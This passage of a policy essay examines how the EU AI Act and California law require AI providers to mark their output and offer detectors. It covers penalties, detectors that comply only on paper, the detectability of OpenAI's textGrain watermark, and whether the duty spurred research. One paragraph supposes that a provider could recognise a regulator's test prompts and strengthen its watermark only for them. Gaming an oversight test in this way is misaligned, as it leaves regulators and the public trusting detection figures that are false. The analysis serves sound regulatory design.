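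The amended Act also allows daily penalties while a breach continues. The table applies the maximum sums to an imaginary provider that earns €10 billion a year, €2 billion of it in the EU.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of worldwide revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine | €300 million | 3% |
| EU daily penalties for 30 days | About €41 million | 0.4% |
| EU daily penalties for a year | About €500 million | 5% |
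| California, one violation a day for a year | About €1.6 million ($1.8 million) | 0.016% |

The EU fine equals 15% of this provider's EU revenue, or €300 million. If marking its output there drove away a tenth of that revenue, the provider would lose €200 million a year, which is less than the fine. If marking drove away 30%, it would lose €600 million, and only the fine combined with a long run of daily penalties would exceed that. Both the fine and the penalties are maximums, and a company that expects to go undetected will discount them, as in the model of two rival providers.

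California's penalty comes to less than an hour and a half of revenue. It might not cover the salaries of the engineers who maintain a detector, so a company that considered only the penalty could save money by not having one. A government lawyer might argue that every unmarked image is a separate violation, which would make the penalty for a million images $5 billion. The law's wording doesn't settle whether that is correct, and a court might be reluctant to impose a penalty so far out of proportion to the harm.

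There is little sign of enforcement yet. Clubic's report of 2 December lists the possible fines but mentions no case. That is unsurprising in the EU, where the duty had only just begun to apply to most of the large services. It is more significant in California, where the duty had applied for four months and journalists had already named the companies they checked. Government lawyers may be questioning providers privately, but a rival deciding whether to comply can't see that.

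### Complying on paper

It is easy to prove that a company has not supplied a detector, but much harder to prove that its detector is inadequate, because neither law sets a minimum accuracy. California requires a tool that "allows a user to assess" whether the provider's system made an image. A detector that misses half the provider's images arguably fails this requirement, but a company could reply that the law requires only a tool and sets no maximum error rate.

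In the EU, the Code may give weak detectors some protection. Following an approved Code creates a presumption that the provider complies with Article 50(2) (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Only 82 organisations signed the section for providers, according to Indicator. Signing is a promise to follow the Code, so a signatory whose detector fails basic tests should lose the presumption. Companies that don't sign may get more requests for information, but regulators would be unwise to inspect signatories less often just because they signed.

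Some detectors are hard to find. According to a guide by the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, before Google opened its portal to everyone, the public had to upload an image to Gemini and ask whether AI had made it. That worked, but someone who had never used Gemini was unlikely to think of trying it.

Detectors that work well individually can still be useless if there are too many of them. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, each with its own watermark key. All hundred companies could pass an inspection, yet a reader checking a suspicious post might have to try a hundred tools.

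A provider can also raise its reported accuracy by leaving out inconclusive results. Suppose its detector examines 100 of the provider's own images, recognises 60, misses 5 and calls 35 inconclusive. Counting only the clear answers gives a detection rate of 92%, but someone who submits one of these images has a 60% chance of having it recognised.

Regular public reports would expose most of these problems. In *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, Santos and Castellanos (2026) criticise the Code for its limited public reporting and civil society oversight. Member states must report their fines to the Commission each year, but those reports don't cover detectors that fail without incurring a fine. A better rule would require each provider to publish the following figures every three months and after every major model release.

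| Problem | Figure to publish |
|---|---|
| Detector is hard to find | Share of first-time users who find it within five minutes |
| Detector is slow or often down | Typical and slowest response times, and hours out of service |
| Too many inconclusive answers | Items recognised as a share of all items submitted |
| Detector reads only untouched files | Detection rate after screenshots, crops and re-uploads |
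| Detector flags too much | False positive rate, with the number of human-made items tested |
| Detector fails on some models | Separate results for every model on sale |

Anyone with access to a public detector can learn in an afternoon which alterations defeat it, so companies would have a weak case for objecting that these figures help attackers. The report also need not include the test files or describe unusual attacks. Small providers have a better case for relief, since a quarterly test could take up much of a small team's time. A regulator could run the test for them with the same software it uses for everyone else.

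The regulator should also test a few providers at random with its own samples. If a company reports a detection rate of 95% but an inspector finds that its detector recognises only 80 of 100 comparable images, the chance of a gap that large arising by luck is below one in a million. Unless the company has an innocent explanation, such as a recent fault, the regulator could formally request the underlying results, because the AI Act separately penalises companies that answer such requests with incorrect or misleading information.

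## Judging the effect on detection research

The economics of regulation supports two opposite predictions about a detection duty. If a company can't sell its product until it solves a problem, it will pay people to solve it, so the duty should produce better detectors. But a company that only needs to meet the requirement will choose the cheapest method that does. Once every provider has built that method into its products, few have a reason to pay for a better one.

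### What exhaust limits forced

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in new cars' exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No company could yet mass-produce a car that clean. Economists call such a rule technology-forcing because it requires more than existing products can deliver. Most 1975 models had a catalytic converter, which breaks down pollutants before they leave the exhaust pipe.

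The idea came before the law. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined it. After 1970 carmakers had to make converters cheap and durable, and the government made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol.

The government's threat to enforce the limits was weaker than it looked. In 1973 a federal court told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to give carmakers another year, partly because keeping most new cars off the market would do so much economic damage. The agency granted the year and set looser interim limits, and Congress later postponed the full limits. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies*, argue that carmakers' investment depended on whether they believed the government would enforce the limits.

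A release condition for AI models would have the same weakness. If every provider failed the detector test, the regulator would have to stop all new releases or lower the standard, and providers would expect it to lower the standard. The threat to stop releases becomes believable once one company passes. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter, which made it harder for its rivals to claim that the limits were impossible. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, which makes it harder for AI companies to make the same claim.

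### The Porter hypothesis

The business economist Michael Porter and his co-author van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find improvements they had overlooked, and that the gains can exceed the cost of complying. Palmer, Oates and Portney replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995) that companies seldom overlook profitable improvements for long, and that the known savings covered only a small part of what companies spent on compliance.

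Later studies mostly support the weaker claim that regulation leads to more research. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, found that US manufacturing industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but saw little sign that they patented more. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, and Environmental Regulation*, did find more patenting as emission limits tightened in the car industry, where the rules demanded a specific improvement.

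For detection, the weaker claim is plausible but the stronger one is not, at least so far. Watermarks have private uses, such as filtering training data, but OpenAI left a finished text watermark unused for years.

### How much detectability textGrain loses

OpenAI developed textGrain to meet the EU rule, so it is the best single test of what the duty produces. Within about a week of its release, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee had analysed when a detector can find it and compared it with Gumbel-max, the scheme in which the key determines every word. They could do this because OpenAI had published a technical report on textGrain.

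Their analysis uses two numbers, p for editing and q for predictability. In a text of n tokens, a share of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing, so an unedited text has p = 0. At each step, the chance that the model picks anything but its most likely word is about n^(−q), so a high q means that the model had little choice of words.

By default, textGrain's table has a fixed number of columns, and textGrain is then detectable in long texts only if p + q is below 1/2. Gumbel-max is detectable whenever 2p + q is below 1, which includes every case where textGrain is detectable and some where it isn't.

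Under both Gumbel-max and textGrain, halving the share of tokens that survive editing quadruples the length of text a detector needs. If the model becomes more certain and the chance of an unexpected word halves, the detector needs twice as much text under Gumbel-max but four times as much under textGrain.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of routine text and gives its most likely token a probability of 99% every time. Nobody edits the text, so p = 0. The remaining probability is 1%, or 1,000^(−2/3), so q = 2/3. For textGrain, p + q is 2/3, above the limit of 1/2. For Gumbel-max, 2p + q is also 2/3, below the limit of 1. Ignoring constant factors, the total evidence is 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 for textGrain and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for Gumbel-max. These figures show how the schemes scale, not their detection rates for a text of this length.

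The gap comes from the ten or so unexpected words. When Gumbel-max picks a word that had a 1% probability, the word's random number is almost always close to 1, so its score averages about 5.2, compared with 1 in unmarked text. In textGrain, the number of columns limits how much evidence a word can supply, however unlikely it was.

Ordinary prose has many more open choices, so q is small and the two limits are nearly equal. Meta's experiments fit this. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Sander and colleagues detected 89% of 200-token answers to everyday questions with textGrain and 91% with their own TextSeal2, a difference well within the margin of error. The loss should matter most for mathematics, code and other predictable text, where OpenAI already reports much lower detection rates.

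A company that switched to Gumbel-max would also need a better detector to benefit. The usual detector adds up the token scores, and with Gumbel-max it has the same limit as textGrain, p + q = 1/2.

### Is this the price of better output?

OpenAI gave up some detectability to keep its answers varied, because the entropy budget limits the key's influence on each word.

But Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that the narrower limit comes from the way OpenAI built textGrain, not from the budget. They construct a toy scheme that uses exactly as much entropy as textGrain and leaves every word's average probability unchanged. At p = 0 and q = 2/3, a detector can find the toy scheme's mark in a long enough text, but not textGrain's. OpenAI could therefore recover some of the loss without making answers more repetitive.

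One remedy is to add columns. By their formulas, about 100 columns would give textGrain the same scaling as Gumbel-max in the 1,000-token example, and further columns would add nothing. However, the software has to fill and solve the table before every marked token, which takes longer with a larger table. OpenAI may therefore have fixed the number of columns to protect speed rather than quality, or it may not have known about the loss.

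In Meta's tests of speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for the main one to check, OpenAI's textGrain favoured detection over speed. When Sander and colleagues ran it to keep all the time saved by drafting, detection of 200-token answers fell to 67%. OpenAI's own method kept detection at 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens in each round. TextSeal2 reached 89% without the slowdown. No law sets a detection rate, so a company that cared only about complying with the law would have had little reason to accept slower output.

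Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's second remedy is a stronger test. Adding up the token scores can hide a few very high ones among hundreds of ordinary ones. The new test counts how many scores fall in the top half of the range expected by chance, then the top quarter, the top eighth and so on, and looks for the excess least likely to arise by chance. Its false positive limit holds for texts of any length. With a fixed number of columns, it can't find marks beyond p + q = 1/2, but it misses fewer marked texts as the texts get longer. If OpenAI added columns, the new test could use the extra evidence, unlike the present one. The guarantees do not yet cover the repeated phrases that OpenAI's software has to handle.

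### What other researchers produced in 2026

Some of the year's work starts from the legal problem. *ChainMark* (2026), a workshop paper that opens with Article 50, argues that earlier schemes don't show companies how to turn a regulator's targets into settings. Its scheme calculates the settings from a maximum false positive rate, a minimum text length and the share of tokens to mark. An auditor with the key can check a text without access to the model. The detector still found 72.8% of marked texts after they were translated into Chinese and back.

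Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, also begin with Article 50(2). They accept that nobody can build a text watermark that survives a determined attacker, and ask what a provider could promise instead. Their detector has separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to the provider and for wrongly clearing one, and returns "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". In a small simulation, they found that a common rule of thumb, which counts only the tokens that survive editing, overstates how much editing a watermark can tolerate by a factor of about two, so a provider that relied on it would promise too much.

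Other researchers have different aims. *CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) hides a message in the text, such as the model's version or the user's identity. The decoder tries every possible value for each part of the message and returns nothing if the risk of a wrong value exceeds a chosen limit. A four-bit part, for example, has 15 wrong values. If a score as high as the best one would arise by chance once in 100,000 tries, the risk is at most 15 in 100,000. The paper's introduction presents this as a tool for providers and does not mention the AI Act, which doesn't require a mark to carry a message.

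Several more papers cite the Act, including *ByteMark* (2026), *TTMark* (2026) and *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026). These citations are weak evidence that the Act motivated the research, since researchers routinely cite a law to show that their subject matters.

| Work | Main contribution | Connection with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain | Sets a limit on the entropy the key uses | OpenAI presents it as a response to the AI Act |
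| *ChainMark* | Calculates settings from a regulator's targets | Opens with Article 50 |
| Delbianco and colleagues | Separate limits on two kinds of error | Opens with Article 50(2) |
| TextSeal | Finds marked passages inside mixed documents | Compliance is one of several motives |
| TextSeal2 | Keeps the mark when a small model drafts the text | Mentions the duty as background |
| CertMark | Limits the risk of reading a hidden message wrongly | None in its introduction |
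| *ByteMark*, *TTMark*, *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* | New watermarking methods | Cite the Act |

### Would the research have happened anyway?

Most of the main ideas in detection research are older than the duty. Aaronson proposed Gumbel-max in 2022, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published green lists in early 2023, and Google was using SynthID-Text in Gemini by 2024. Puccetti dates the field largely to 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains this timing better than any law.

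OpenAI also invented a text watermark without a law requiring it. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes someone familiar with that earlier tool, who told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The duty's clearest effect was to get such tools into use. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite the AI Act as their reason for marking text.

Widespread use then creates new research problems, much as the exhaust limits turned Houdry's idea into a durable car part. In Meta's experiments, about a third of the text came from tokens that replaced or followed a small model's drafts, so a watermark that failed on those tokens would be much weaker. But Google was working on this problem for its voluntary watermark, so here too the duty probably sped up work that had begun without it.

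The duty has also increased outside scrutiny. Other researchers cited textGrain's technical report in the same month that OpenAI published the tool. Milis and colleagues cited it in their work on public detectors, and *Watermarkability* (2026) cited it too. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee could not have analysed textGrain if OpenAI had not published it.

Counting papers or patents before and after the duty took effect would help to show its effect on detection research, but no sound count seems to exist yet. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so most applications from August 2026 will appear only in early 2028. Papers appear sooner, but their numbers would have risen after ChatGPT with or without a law. The right starting date for the comparison is also uncertain, because companies could prepare for the duty as soon as the EU adopted it. For example, TextSeal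 appeared in May 2026, three months before the duty applied, and listed compliance as a motive.

A better study would compare research on watermarking with research on content-only detection. ChatGPT increased interest in both, but the EU's Code of Practice makes only watermarks compulsory. If the number of watermarking papers grew faster than the number on content-only detection after the first draft of the Code in December 2025, and the two had grown at similar rates before, the law would be a likely cause. The researcher would still have to check whether the additional papers improved detection or just described variations on known schemes.

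On present evidence, the duty has probably changed which problems researchers work on more than how many fundamental ideas they produce. ChainMark and the paper by Delbianco and colleagues try to make a watermark's guarantees checkable, which matters much more once a regulator has to judge them.

### Naming a method or naming a result

American rules on power stations show how the wording of a duty can influence research. Before 1990, the rules for new coal-fired plants effectively required scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, and set a removal rate of up to 90%. Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found that new patents in those years made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. A 1990 law instead limited total emissions and let plants trade permits. Scrubber patents then became less common, but the new ones led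 to scrubbers that removed more sulphur.

Some of the recent watermarking work resembles the earlier period. Sander and colleagues require a commercial watermark to keep the model's word probabilities, leave answers varied, add little delay and preserve the time saved by drafting. They then try to detect as much as possible within those limits. They don't require the watermark to survive editing, although editing is the most common way text watermarks are defeated outside the laboratory. Companies are reducing the watermark's effect on their own products faster than they are making it survive editing, which is the problem that matters most to a teacher.

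Article 50(2) requires output to be marked and detectable, and the Code specifies methods for doing this. A company may use another technique if it proves that the technique is at least as good, but without a figure for detection after editing, nobody can say what "at least as good" means. The inventor of a better system would therefore have to argue over the standard as well as meet it, while a company with an ordinary watermark would face few questions.

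Under a rule that requires only a watermark, the number of columns in textGrain doesn't affect compliance. If the rule instead required OpenAI to detect a set share of edited or highly predictable texts, OpenAI would have a reason to add columns or adopt the stronger test. It might also use a private log, if the rule allowed one, for text that can't hold a watermark, as Honda used a different engine.

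The main danger of rewarding a result is that companies learn to recognise the test. Volkswagen installed software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. An AI provider could likewise use a stronger watermark on prompts that look like a regulator's, so the regulator would need to keep its prompts secret and change them often. The regulator would also have to choose a target without knowing exactly what companies could achieve, and set a lower one for predictable text.

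### Test sets, prizes and public funding

Shared test sets would be the cheapest addition to the duty. OpenAI reports results at a false positive rate of 1%, while Meta used 0.1%. CertMark tested news summaries and stories on two small open models, and ChainMark's best-known figure is for text translated into Chinese and back. None of these results shows which scheme would work best in a school. If everyone used the same prompts, edits and false positive rate, a provider could not choose the conditions that suited its own method, and a newcomer could show that its method was better.

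A prize suits a goal that the funder can define but doesn't know how to reach, such as detecting 200-token texts after someone has replaced a quarter of the words. The funder pays only if somebody succeeds. Another prize could go to whoever breaks the winning scheme, since a company has little reason to publicise attacks on its own product. Prizes work less well for researchers who can't afford months of unpaid work, and a winner might keep the details secret unless the rules require publication.

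Public funding is better for work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as measuring error rates in smaller languages, building marks that survive in open-weight models, or developing detection that works across providers. Grants can produce a common detection method, but they can't make rivals adopt it. *ByteMark* proposes a single watermark that would work across different language models, but warns that losing the shared key would expose every participant's mark. Puccetti, whose study the European Commission paid for, concludes that no existing method can make providers' systems work together unless the providers and regulators agree to it.

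Funding also achieves little if researchers can't access the detection tools. Thomas Souverain, an AI ethics researcher in Paris, told Desmarais that OpenAI should release textGrain as open source so outsiders could look for faults. OpenAI plans to do so, and Rijo reports that it also promised to add detail to its technical report. A funder could require this openness of any provider it gives a grant, and a regulator could require providers to let independent researchers test the live system.
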